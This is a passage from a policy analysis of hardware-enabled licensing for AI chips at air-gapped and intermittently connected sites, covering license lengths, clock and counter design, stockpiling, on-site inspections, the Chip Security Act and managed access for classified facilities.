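Giving each site its own keys and quota, held in a separate module, would limit what a thief could get from any one module. A small standby server at each site could cover outages. With a three-day quota, it could keep a 10,000-chip site running through a long weekend and would give the local operator only 30,000 chip-days.

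## Longer licenses, stored licenses and sites that connect now and then

A site doesn't need a signing server if its chips hold enough allowance to last from one delivery to the next. The authority can sign longer licenses or send spare ones for the site to store. Neither option requires new equipment in the building, but both lengthen the stopping delay by an amount that depends on how often deliveries come and how late they can be.

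### How long a license has to last

If a courier comes every *D* days and may be up to *L* days late, chips need a license validity period, *V*, of at least *D* + *L* days to run without a break.

If the authority decides *t* days after a delivery to stop renewing, the chips have *V* − *t* days left. If the decision is equally likely on any day of the cycle, it comes *D*/2 days after a delivery on average, so the average stopping delay is *V* − *D*/2. The delay is longest, at the full *V* days, when the decision comes just after a delivery.

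At the example site, *D* is 30 days. Setting *L* at 15 days leaves time to replace a rejected disc or resolve a problem with a courier's clearance. *V* is then 45 days, and the stopping delay is 30 days on average and 45 at most. A connected site on daily licenses would stop within a day.

An owner who plans to defy the authority will probably wait for a delivery first, so the authority should expect 45 days in that case. The average is a better guide for an emergency unrelated to the site, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability in somebody else's model.

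If the site also stores *S* days' worth of unused licenses for each chip, the average rises to *V* − *D*/2 + *S* and the worst case to *V* + *S*. The table assumes that deliveries can be 15 days late on any schedule. The staff hours use the earlier estimate of 28 hours for each one-way delivery plus 160 hours a year for training and audits.

| Deliveries | Validity needed, which is also the worst delay | Average delay | Worst delay with 30 days of unused licenses | Staff hours a year |
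|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 22 days | 18.5 days | 52 days | 1,620 |
| Monthly (30 days) | 45 days | 30 days | 75 days | 500 |
| Quarterly (90 days) | 105 days | 60 days | 135 days | 270 |
| Yearly | 380 days | 197.5 days | 410 days | 190 |

Weekly deliveries take more than three times as much staff time as monthly ones but cut the average delay by less than half, because both schedules allow 15 days for lateness. When *V* is as short as possible, the average delay is *D*/2 + *L*, so an extra day of possible lateness adds twice as much to it as an extra day between visits. A monthly courier who is never more than three days late would give an average delay of 18 days, slightly less than the weekly schedule in the table, with a quarter of the trips.

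The example site could pass the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 29 days. The worst delay stays below 29 days only if licenses are delivered weekly and the site has few in storage.

Long licenses also delay security fixes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a processor that checks how an AI chip is used and accepts new rules only when the right parties have signed them. To stop owners from ignoring updates, each license would specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run. With three-month licenses, a site could still ignore an update for three months. Stored licenses would extend the delay, because the authority would have signed them before the update existed, so they would specify an older version.

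### Limits on time and limits on work

A license can expire on a set date or after a set amount of work. Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which last 5.8 days at the two billion cycles a second assumed so far, or about 6.8 days at 1.7 billion. Halving the clock speed makes the license last twice as long but gives the owner no more computing.

A chip can enforce a work limit without knowing the date, which helps where the owner controls every outside source of time. However, an idle chip keeps its allowance indefinitely, and Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly leave a chip unused to save up time. In the 2024 design, the owner would have to save licenses that the chip had not yet loaded, because switching the chip off erases what is left of its current license.

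If the owner of the example site drew licenses for all 10,000 chips but kept half of them switched off for a year, those 5,000 chips would have about 1.8 million chip-days in reserve, enough to run for a year after the authority stopped signing. The owner would lose a year's use of expensive hardware, so this makes sense mainly for an owner who expects a cutoff.

Expiry dates keep owners from stockpiling licenses. O'Gara and colleagues suggest real-time clocks partly for this reason, since these track actual time instead of the time since the chip started. The clock has to run while the chip is off, in storage or in transit, so it needs a battery inside the protected enclosure. An ordinary quartz clock is accurate enough, because a drift of 20 parts per million adds up to about ten minutes a year.

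Tampering is a much bigger problem than drift. O'Gara and colleagues call for research on attackers who slow the clock by changing its surroundings or interfering with its power supply. If an owner made the clock run 10 percent slow, a 45-day license would last 50 days, and at half speed it would last 90. Sensors could detect abnormal conditions and make the chip delete its keys, but a false alarm could disable a working chip at a site where a replacement might take weeks to arrive.

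Recent work on ordinary processors suggests that it is hard to protect a clock from the machine's own operator. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the trustworthiness of digital clocks, finds that the protected areas of a processor, called trusted execution environments, often have too little direct access to the hardware to secure their time. A compromised operating system can delay the time readings that Intel's SGX gives to protected software. ARM's TrustZone has its own secure counter and timer, but attackers can reach them through software flaws, which researchers regularly discover.

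Checking the time over a network doesn't solve this. *TriHaRd* (2025), which proposes a more resilient clock for protected software, considers an attacker who controls the operating system and delays time messages in one direction, so that the machine misjudges its own clock. The attacker can also let a clock run slow and then jump to the correct time when necessary. At an air-gapped site, the owner could do the same between visits. A clock for chip licensing would therefore have to be wired to the circuit that checks the license, with no outside software in between.

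*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a signed license with both a work budget and an expiry date. The chip enforces these limits without a network, and the device halts when it reaches either one. Suppose a license covers 45 days of work and expires after 45 days. If the owner slows the clock to half speed, the license lasts 90 days but still allows only 45 days of work. If the owner leaves the chip idle, the license expires unused. To gain much, the owner would have to defeat both the clock and the work meter.

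### Keeping track of used licenses

Work limits need a permanent record on the chip, because otherwise an owner could keep reusing the same license. On existing chips, the space for that record may determine how short a license can be.

In Petrie's 2024 design, each license would burn one of the chip's few spare eFuses. With 100 spare fuses and a five-year life, a chip could load one license about every 18 days. With 30 fuses, each license would have to cover 61 days.

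The six small licenses a month at the example site would use up the fuses too soon. A chip that used a 5.8-day license each time would burn all 100 fuses in about 19 months and could not record another license. Restarts also burn fuses. At the failure rates given earlier, the average chip would restart between four and 12 times in five years, which raises the shortest practical license to between 19 and 21 days. Planned reboots need not burn extra fuses if staff schedule them for the moment a license runs out.

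The number of free fuses also limits connected sites. Even with a perfect internet connection, a chip with 100 free fuses can't use daily licenses for five years. Each license would have to last about 18 days, so the authority might have to wait that long for the chip to stop. On older chips that receive licensing through a firmware update, an air gap would therefore add less delay than it would if connected chips could use daily licenses.

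New chips could have room for many more licenses. The counter variant of Petrie's 2025 design has 2,000 antifuses per block, so daily licenses for five years would leave about 175 to cover restarts. But the high voltage that writes to an antifuse comes from outside the block, and Petrie notes that an attacker might disable it. If the block added the allowance without checking that the write had worked, the owner could use one license repeatedly. The block could prevent this by reading the antifuse back before accepting the license.

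Licenses limited only by date avoid the memory problem. If a license covers all of March, loading it ten times that month gives the chip no extra time, so the chip doesn't need to record its use. After a restart, the chip can load the same license again without waiting for a courier. The drawback is that enforcement depends entirely on the clock. If the license also has a work budget, the chip needs a permanent record again.

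### Stockpiled licenses

Small surpluses build up quickly. If the authority sent 45 days of work for each chip every 30 days, the site would save 15 days per chip with each delivery, or 180 days after a year. Even the six 5.8-day licenses leave a surplus of 4.7 days a month, or about 57 days a year, on a chip that never restarts.

The authority can prevent most of this with a cap that requires no data from the site. A chip can't have used more than one day of full-speed work for each day since licensing began, so the authority never issues more in total than the elapsed time plus *V*. At the example site, the first delivery would contain 45 days of work and each later one would contain 30 days. A chip that ran continuously would have 45 days left after every delivery.

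The cap doesn't account for idle time. If a chip was off for 30 percent of the year, its owner would have saved another 110 days. Restarts, by contrast, use up allowance that the cap doesn't replace. The authority would have to add some spare licenses, and an owner whose chips restarted less often than expected could keep the unused ones.

A limit inside the chip wouldn't solve this either. *Resourced Authority* describes a hardware maximum for each license, which would stop someone with a stolen signing key from issuing a single license for ten years. But an owner could still keep ten ordinary licenses on a disc and load them one after another.

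#### Proof of use

For the proof of use that Petrie suggests, each chip would sign a report stating the number of the last license it had used. The authority would subtract that from the number of the last license it had issued for the chip to find how many licenses were still available.

These reports would be good evidence in the 2024 design, because a chip loads its next license only after the last one has run out or the chip has restarted, so an owner can't mark ten licenses as used and save their allowances for later. If designers let the balance survive a power cut, the chip would have to report that balance too.

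A secret site would have trouble releasing the reports, because each one identifies a chip and two successive reports show how heavily that chip has been used. Reviewers at the example site would have to approve 10,000 reports every month.

The site could release one short statement instead of 10,000 separate reports. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a scenario in which air-gapped government or military data centers release only minimal, verifiable statements of compliance. For licensing, the statement might be that every chip at the site has used license number 40 or a later one. A reviewer could read it in a few seconds, and it would reveal far less than the separate reports.

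But a machine inside the site would have to check all the reports and sign that statement, and the authority would have to trust that machine much as it would trust an issuing server. A single broken chip would also make the statement false. If the owner could leave broken chips out, it could claim that a few hundred working ones had failed and keep their licenses, and the authority couldn't easily tell without someone to look at the chips.

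#### Licenses with dates

If the chips have trustworthy clocks, expiry dates disable old licenses without any report from the site, but they don't disable stored licenses for future months. If a courier delivers 12 licenses per chip in January, one for each month, the January license stops working in February, but the other 11 will each work in their own month. The authority might therefore have to wait almost a year for the chips to stop. It could shorten the wait by requiring a signed marker for each new month, which would require another delivery or a telephone call.

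For a secret site, combining a date with the elapsed-time cap is probably best, because neither requires anything to leave the building. Proof of use is most valuable for chips without a secure clock, but those are likely to be older chips, and some may also be unable to attest to their license use.

### Sites that connect now and then

Ships, field bases and remote stations that connect now and then can handle some renewals online instead of by courier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on the governance of open AI models, proposes that chips at air-gapped or intermittently connected sites check their licenses locally and renew them whenever a connection or physical delivery is available. The paper accepts weaker real-time enforcement to preserve sovereignty and flexibility. It compares this approach to nuclear safeguards, which combine continuous monitoring with physical inspections.

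Each contact should refill the chip's reserve to a fixed level. If every contact added 30 days instead, a ship that connected daily would gain 30 days of allowance for each day it used. Dated licenses make this easy because the new expiry date replaces the old one. With work limits, the authority must either know how much allowance the chip has left or use the elapsed-time cap.

The reserve of stored licenses has to cover the longest expected outage, plus a margin for repairs. A station that is online most of the year but can lose its link for 40 days needs at least a 40-day reserve. If its reserve covered only the average outage of two hours, the chips would stop during the long one.

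A large reserve makes a well-connected site slow to stop. Suppose a ship that may be silent for 60 days keeps a 75-day reserve. If it tops up every day in port, its chips can run for about 75 more days after the authority decides to stop them. The example site has no link, but its average delay is only 30 days because its allowance runs down between visits. The authority can't take back the ship's allowance over the link, since the owner could block any message ordering the chips to halt.

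The authority could vary the reserve to reduce this delay. The ship might normally have a 10-day reserve and receive 75 days of allowance only before a long voyage. If it made two 60-day voyages a year, the authority could stop its chips within 10 days for most of the remaining 245 days. But the authority would learn from each request for a long license that the ship was about to leave, which a navy might consider secret. Keeping the larger reserve all year would hide the ship's movements.

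#### Satellite links as a backup

Petrie (2025) recommends licenses that last long enough, for example several days, for a site to restore communication by another route after a network failure. A second route lets the site keep a smaller license reserve, but only if it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. If a station's main link can be down for 40 days and a satellite terminal can replace it within five days, a reserve of about a week may be enough. If the same storm can disable both, the reserve needs to last until one of them can be restored.

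Slow links can carry the licenses easily. At one megabit a second, sending one 200-byte license to each of 10,000 chips takes 16 seconds. The random-nonce version of the 2025 design would need about 21 minutes to send its requests and 85 minutes to receive the answers. For a ship with 100 chips, the same exchange would take about a minute in total. The crew could send the requests during one satellite contact and collect the answers during the next, as long as the chips stayed on.

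If a ship stopped transmitting to hide its position, any chip that used random nonces would stay idle after a restart until the ship could transmit again, however large its reserve had been.

The reserve also protects sites from failures at the authority's end. A cyberattack on the signing service would stop every chip on daily licenses within a day, including those with perfect connections. An authority that expected recovery to take a week would have to give all its sites at least a week's allowance.

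#### Real and feigned outages

If the rules are strict, an owner gains little by pretending that the link is down, because the chips use up their reserve and halt whether or not the outage is real. Pretending helps only if the authority responds to an outage by granting something extra, or lets the site postpone an update or report while it is offline.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes rules that would give owners some reason to pretend they can't connect. A chip that misses a check-in would lose some capabilities but not shut down immediately, so that legitimate users could keep working. The benefit of pretending would depend on how severely the chips were restricted. If the example site's 10,000 chips kept running at 10 percent of full speed, they would together do the work of 1,000 unrestricted chips for as long as the owner didn't check in. At 1 percent, they would do the work of 100.

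Slowing the chip may also be the wrong restriction for a ship or hospital that needs prompt answers from a model. The chip could instead lose its fast links to other chips and keep working by itself. Large training runs would then be impractical, but small models could still answer at normal speed. A large model that needs several chips would stop working, so the operator would have to keep a smaller one ready.

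Nobody can prove from inside a site that a message failed to arrive, so the authority would need outside evidence of an outage. A satellite operator could confirm a fault, other customers might have lost the same service, and weather records might support a claim about a storm. Repeated outages at update deadlines would also be suspicious. If a link is down on 10 percent of days at random, three separate deadlines would all fall on outages only one time in a thousand. But real outages often last for days, so missing three deadlines in the same week would prove little.

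Military sites may refuse to provide such evidence, because a ship's location or the state of its communications can be secret. The authority would then do better to agree on the size of the reserve in advance and grant no extensions for reported outages. If a ship stayed out of contact longer than planned, its chips would stop working. A navy that couldn't accept that risk would ask for a larger reserve, or for licenses that never expire.

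## Inspecting sites that cannot report remotely

Inspectors can visit a disconnected site to collect information that its chips can't send out. Most importantly, they can check that the licensed chips are still there. This can catch a smuggler who keeps claiming licenses in the original buyer's name.

Nobody appears to have published a protocol for inspecting licensed chips at an air-gapped site. The procedure below combines chip attestation with ordinary auditing.

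### What inspectors can check

Inspectors need to do more than count machines. In March 2026, the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing three people of conspiring to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers with restricted AI chips to buyers in China. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026), the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers at a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels. Whether or not the allegations are proven, they are a useful warning, because the method is cheap and could fool an inspector who only counted boxes and read serial numbers.

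The inspector connects a small reader, which sends the chip a nonce, checks the signed attestation that comes back and looks up the chip's ID on the authority's list. A dummy server fails this check because it can't imitate a chip's signature.

A visit to the example site might go like this:

1. On arrival, the inspectors ask staff to stop moving hardware in or out of the building. They count the racks and servers.
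2. They draw rack positions at random from a numbered floor plan. They do this only after arriving, so that the owner can't prepare those positions in advance.
3. At each position, the reader challenges a chip and records its ID and firmware version.
4. The inspectors compare the seals on the servers with photographs from the last visit.
5. If the site has an on-site license server, they read its signed total and check the fingerprint of its log.
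6. They hand over the next month's licenses.

In step 3, the owner could cheat by passing the nonce to the real chip in another building. The inspector can make this harder by having staff unplug the server's other network cables before the challenge. That would interrupt any job running across many servers, so the owner would probably want the visit to happen during planned maintenance. The inspector might also open a few servers to look for a hidden radio. Those servers would usually have to be switched off first, and under Petrie's 2024 design each chip inside would lose the rest of its current license.

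Inspectors can compare the total chip-days the license server has issued with the number of listed chips. In 30 days, 10,000 chips can use at most 300,000 chip-days, plus the 345 to 960 that restarts would waste if the server issued one-day licenses. If the server had issued 330,000, the extra 10 percent would be enough to run about 1,000 unlisted chips all month. A lower total would not rule out unlisted chips, because the owner might have left some listed chips idle and used their chip-days to run unlisted ones.

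Delivering licenses during the inspection gives the authority some leverage, since the inspectors can withhold the licenses until they have finished checking. For chips that use random nonces, the inspectors could also bring a signing module, collect the site's 10 million nonces and sign them all in about 17 minutes. The nonces could stay in the building, and the authority wouldn't have to leave a signing key with the owner. If the site's rules didn't allow the module to leave, staff could destroy it in front of the inspectors.

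A chip that restarted between visits would still have to wait for the next visit, 15 days away on average. At the failure rates given earlier, these waits would leave about 3 to 9 percent of the site's chips idle, compared with 9 to 22 percent when a monthly courier carries the requests and answers.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to check every chip to have a good chance of finding that some are missing. Suppose *N* chips should be at the site and *m* of them are gone. A randomly chosen chip is present with probability 1 − *m*/*N*. If inspectors check *n* chips, the probability that all of them are present is about (1 − *m*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the probability of finding at least one gap is

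1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 100 of the example site's 10,000 chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives a chance of 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 percent, of discovering that at least one is missing. The formula allows for picking the same chip twice. Inspectors who avoid repeats need slightly fewer checks, as the table below shows. The table's times assume a pair of inspectors needs five minutes per chip.

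| Chips missing | Share of the site | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Time for one pair of inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 100 | 1% | 294 | 25 hours |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,588 | 216 hours |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 | 792 hours |

Sampling is therefore good at finding large thefts but often misses small ones. This suits a scheme that aims to prevent large training runs, because ten chips add very little to such a run. But an owner with a hundred sites could take ten chips from each, for a total of 1,000.

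Which chips inspectors check matters as much as how many, because thieves would probably take whole servers. If 12 of the site's 1,250 servers were missing, inspectors who checked all eight chips in each of 38 servers would walk less, but they would have only a 31 percent chance of finding the theft after checking 304 chips. Checking one chip in each of 275 servers would raise that chance to 95 percent.

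The checks can also be spread over several visits. If the courier's monthly visit included random checks of 25 chips, each visit would have a 22 percent chance of detecting the theft of 1 percent of the chips. Over twelve visits, the chance would rise to 95 percent, provided the stolen chips stayed missing throughout. These checks would add about 50 person-hours a year to the 500 estimated earlier for one-way deliveries, while checking 300 chips every month would add 600. Neither figure includes the time of the site's own staff, who would have to escort the inspectors.

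Inspectors could work faster by connecting one reader to the management network and challenging all 10,000 chips at once. They would then need the physical sample only to confirm that the answers came from inside the building. A classified site might refuse to connect the reader, or agree only if the reader never left the site.

Gaps can have causes other than theft. A broken chip may be unable to sign, and its replacement won't be on the list until the owner reports it. If half a percent of the chips were broken, a sample of 300 would include one or two on average. The owner could keep broken chips for inspectors to see, but this would give the owner a reason to present a broken chip under the serial number of a working one that had been removed. Technicians could check the markings under the heat sink or send a few chips back to the manufacturer, although a secret site might not let chips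 leave.

### What happens between visits

An inspection shows where the chips are on one day. An owner who knows the date in advance can move the chips out the day after one visit and return them the day before the next. The 12 servers in the example would fit in one truck, so even a day's notice could be enough to bring them back from a hidden site in the same country. Returning them from another continent in time would be much harder.

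Surprise visits make it riskier for an owner to remove chips temporarily. Suppose inspectors visit four times a year at random times and check 300 chips each time. If the owner removes 100 chips, or 1 percent of the total, the inspectors have about a 61 percent chance of finding out if the chips are gone for 90 days, but only about a 10 percent chance if they are gone for ten. However, ten days of computing on 100 chips is worth little, and moving the servers twice would be costly and could damage them.

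Some records cover the time between inspections. A broken seal shows somebody opened a cabinet, but not who or why. A chip's license counter shows roughly how much work the chip has done, and a sudden rise in restarts may mean somebody unplugged and moved it.

None of these records show what the chips computed. A chip that spent a month forecasting weather could have used the same number of licenses and run the same firmware as one that spent the month training a language model. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to job records, program code or saved copies of a model. The host could agree to let them rerun a recorded part of a job on a computer that stayed inside the site and compare the results. But this involves the information that most isolated sites are trying to protect, so it would need a separate agreement.

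Inspectors who discover a theft can withhold the new licenses, but the stolen chips could keep running until their existing licenses expire. With the 45-day licenses from the previous section, delivered every 30 days, chips that were running when inspectors arrived would have about 15 days left if the owner had no other licenses stored.

### How inspections compare with remote checks

Most research on chip inspections concerns smuggling and compares site visits with ways of locating chips remotely. The most detailed comparison is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen.

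The report assesses whether physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. Feldgoise explained to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the other methods all fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

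In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from within 100 kilometers. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described such checks as harder to fake than GPS, although less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell most countries apart but not individual buildings.

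CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. They therefore recommend pings as the main method, with inspections to follow up suspicious results. They describe the cost of location verification as feasible but "non-trivial" and warn that the shortcomings of these checks have received too little attention.

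Chips at air-gapped sites can't answer a ping from outside, so they have to be inspected in person, which CSET found less cost-effective. The disadvantage may be smaller at a licensed site, because somebody already has to travel there with the licenses, and one trip can cover thousands of chips in the same building. CSET's simulations covered exported chips spread across many owners and countries, so they don't directly measure the cost of adding a few checks to a courier's visit.

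Avellar's 2026 IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, similarly describes on-site inspections as effective but labor-intensive, and best for high-risk exports. It suggests using timing checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. At an air-gapped site, only license records and inspection visits could provide that first warning.

Avellar also considers video walkthroughs, in which an auditor directs someone at the site to point a camera at particular machines. Walkthroughs cost less than visits but are easier to stage, and an owner could now use AI to generate false footage. They would suit a remote research station with no secrets and a working network connection. A classified site would have to release images of its equipment, and approval for that would be harder to get than for almost any license request.

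The supply of inspectors is also limited. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, was underfunded and relied on outdated technology as of July 2026, according to Avellar. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar doesn't expect that to close the gap. Accredited private auditors could do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

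#### A timing server inside the site

An air-gapped site could use timing checks if the authority placed a trusted server inside it. Inspectors would seal the server in place, so they would know where it was without GPS. The server would ping the chips over the site's internal network and keep a signed record for the next visit.

The short distance would make the check much more precise. A signal travels about 200 meters through fiber in a microsecond, so a reply within ten microseconds must come from less than a kilometer away. But a chip may need far longer than that to calculate a signature. A designer would have to separate the quick reply from the signature and also prevent another device in the building from giving the quick reply for an absent chip.

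With hourly checks, the server would check the chips 720 times between monthly visits, so an owner could no longer remove chips the day after an inspection. If the server also issued licenses, it could refuse them to any chip that answered too slowly. With one-day licenses, a stolen chip would then stop working within a day instead of running until the next visit.

The authority would have to trust the timing server much as it would an issuing server. An owner could try to move the timing server along with the chips or tamper with its clock. There appears to be no public test of such a server at an air-gapped AI site.

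### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would permit inspections as one way to check on exported AI chips. The bill is a response to large-scale smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The bill would not create operating licenses, and a chip that failed a check would keep running.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act present its limits as a strength. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says the text rules out any reading that would require mechanisms "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." An operating license is close to what most people mean by a kill switch, so a regulator who wanted to require such licenses would probably need a different law.

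The bill also covers fewer disconnected sites than the public debate might suggest. *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee's March announcement, describes a version that applies to advanced chips exported to or transferred within a foreign country. That version would not cover El Capitan or other classified machines in the United States, but it could cover an isolated cluster belonging to a foreign company or an allied government.

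#### Audits for air-gapped data centers

CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that the bill protects offline deployments such as air-gapped data centers because it allows periodic on-site audits instead of remote checks. This answers the objection that a tracking law would require every chip to connect to the internet, but the audits would still not be easy. A foreign defense ministry might not feel protected by a rule that let it keep its air gap but required it to admit an auditor working for an American chipmaker.

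The protection also depends on who chooses the method. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says that companies could choose the method that suits them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reads the committee's version as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the quoted passage does direct the secretary of commerce to require a mechanism. If the department eventually required pings for all chips, air-gapped sites would need an exception. CSET recommends letting companies choose at first, but would let BIS mandate particular methods after a trial period.

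An owner might also prefer something weaker than an audit. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location pings as the bill's options. A company attestation here is a firm's own statement about its chips, not a signed message from the chip. It would be the easiest option for a secret site, but the authority would learn only what the firm chose to declare.

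#### Periodic or short-notice visits

The committee's text refers to "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved location. Rehman objects that this doesn't require surprise visits, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came. Rehman notes that nuclear inspectors make both scheduled and short-notice visits.

The objection is sound for an owner willing to cheat, but "periodic" doesn't forbid surprise visits, and the Commerce Department could add them when it writes the detailed rules. A secret site has reason to want notice, because staff have to cover screens, arrange escorts and check visitors' clearances. Inspectors can't make a surprise visit to a ship in the middle of the ocean. For most air-gapped buildings, the authority could combine scheduled deliveries with a few short-notice inspections a year, giving the owner enough time to hide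 documents but not to bring truckloads of servers back from abroad.

Rehman also criticizes the deadlines. The original bill, introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require basic security mechanisms, but the committee's version allows a year. A separate study of stronger mechanisms could take two years, and any requirement based on it could take another two. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the first requirements might not apply until December 2027 and the stronger ones until about the end of 2030.

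#### The bill's status in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on March 26, 2026. By July, lawmakers were trying to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defense authorization bill, a move Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements.

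On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled support for the three chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add all three.

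As of December 5, the Chip Security Act is not yet law but is likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than half a century. The negotiators could still change the wording on audits. Faisal describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring," which does not specify how often anyone would have to visit a site.

### Keeping secrets from inspectors

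Arms-control treaties already let inspectors into places that hold unrelated secrets. They do this through managed access, rules that let inspectors check agreed facts while the host hides everything else.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives the most detailed list of methods. A member state can request a challenge inspection of almost any site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It can also limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present, and let inspectors choose some of the buildings or rooms at random instead of opening them all. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so these rules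 have little practical history.

The Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to a country's nuclear sites. It also lets the host arrange managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety and security requirements, or prevent the spread of information useful for making nuclear weapons. These arrangements must not stop inspectors from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear activities. The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for a particular building at a site where inspectors are already working.

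In 2004, Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels and spent months negotiating with the IAEA over what inspectors could see. They agreed that inspectors would check the equipment around the centrifuges without fully seeing the machines. An AI site could make a similar agreement, letting inspectors verify the licenses going in and the signed totals coming out while keeping most of the cluster covered.

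The comparison is limited because the host can log off the computers at a chemical plant while inspectors examine the chemicals, whereas inspectors at a data center need to check the computers themselves. Staff could finish or pause secret jobs and clear the chips' memory first, but the inspectors would still need the sampled chips to be running.

#### A managed visit to the example site

The authority and the owner could agree in advance that inspectors may learn only these facts: the number of chips, whether the sampled chips are on the list, whether their firmware is approved, whether the seals are intact and how much of its license allowance the site has used. Staff would cover screens and the labels that identify users or projects. They could also cover the racks outside the sample once the inspectors had counted them.

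The reader could show only a green or red light for each chip, without displaying or storing its ID. The inspectors would learn that 300 chips had passed but not which ones. Nuclear arms-control researchers have developed a similar idea, called an information barrier, for checking warheads without revealing their design.

The owner and the authority would both have to trust the reader. The owner might fear that it copied data, and the authority might fear that the owner had rigged it to show a passing result. To reduce both risks, the inspectors could bring several identical readers. The owner would choose some at random to take apart, and the inspectors would use one of the others. The site could keep or destroy all the readers afterwards.

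Even a well-managed visit would show inspectors the size of the building, the cooling equipment and perhaps how the racks connect. From the number of chips, an expert could estimate the largest model that the site could train in a given time. An intelligence agency might consider that estimate secret, but hiding the number of chips would also prevent inspectors from calculating what share was missing.

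#### Who the inspectors are

If the license authority is part of the owner's government, it can send inspectors with the right clearance. Inspections of an American laboratory by cleared American officials would extend existing security checks. People who understand AI hardware and hold the highest clearances might be hard to find, but one small team could cover many sites.

Inspection is harder for a foreign regulator or treaty body, because governments rarely let foreign inspectors into their most secret buildings. The host government's own officials could inspect the site and send the foreign body a signed result. This would reveal a dishonest contractor, but if the government itself cheated, the foreign body would have no independent evidence of it.

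A mixed team would give somewhat better evidence. The foreign inspectors could wait in an unclassified room, pick chip positions at random and supply the reader. Host officials would take the reader to the chips and return with the results. The foreign inspectors would still have to trust that the officials had gone to the right racks. Setting a short time limit for each chip and requiring the officials to remove seals and bring them back would make cheating harder.

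#### Separating AI data centers from military sites

Governments could avoid some of these disputes by keeping large AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities. Inspectors would then not pass weapons stores, radar equipment or command rooms on their way to a data center. A host would also have less reason to claim that a visit was an excuse to spy on something nearby.

The measure would cost least for data centers that have not been built yet, because a government could plan for it when choosing land and power connections. Moving an existing cluster could be expensive and stop its work for months. Using separate buildings on one campus would help less, because visitors would still enter the campus. The problem can also arise within a single building. Inspectors visiting Tuolumne, an unclassified machine at Lawrence Livermore, would enter the data center that also houses El Capitan.

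Separation works best for commercial clusters and for military offices that use ordinary AI services. It helps little where the computing itself is secret, as with nuclear weapons simulations or intelligence analysis. Moving such a machine to an isolated site would protect secrets at neighboring facilities but would not hide the machine's work from inspectors, and it could make the machine easier to find and attack.

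A government could also misuse the rule by declaring a large AI cluster part of a military base to keep inspectors out. To prevent this, an agreement could require inspections of every site with more than a certain number of chips, wherever it is. The government would then have to accept managed access or ask for an exemption. Some nuclear safeguards agreements have a similar exemption, which lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for certain military uses.

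## Exemptions for military and classified sites

A government that rejects couriers, license servers and inspectors at its secret sites could exempt the chips there from licensing. No published chip-licensing design appears to set terms for such an exemption, which could take several forms that differ greatly in who has control.

### Four kinds of exemption

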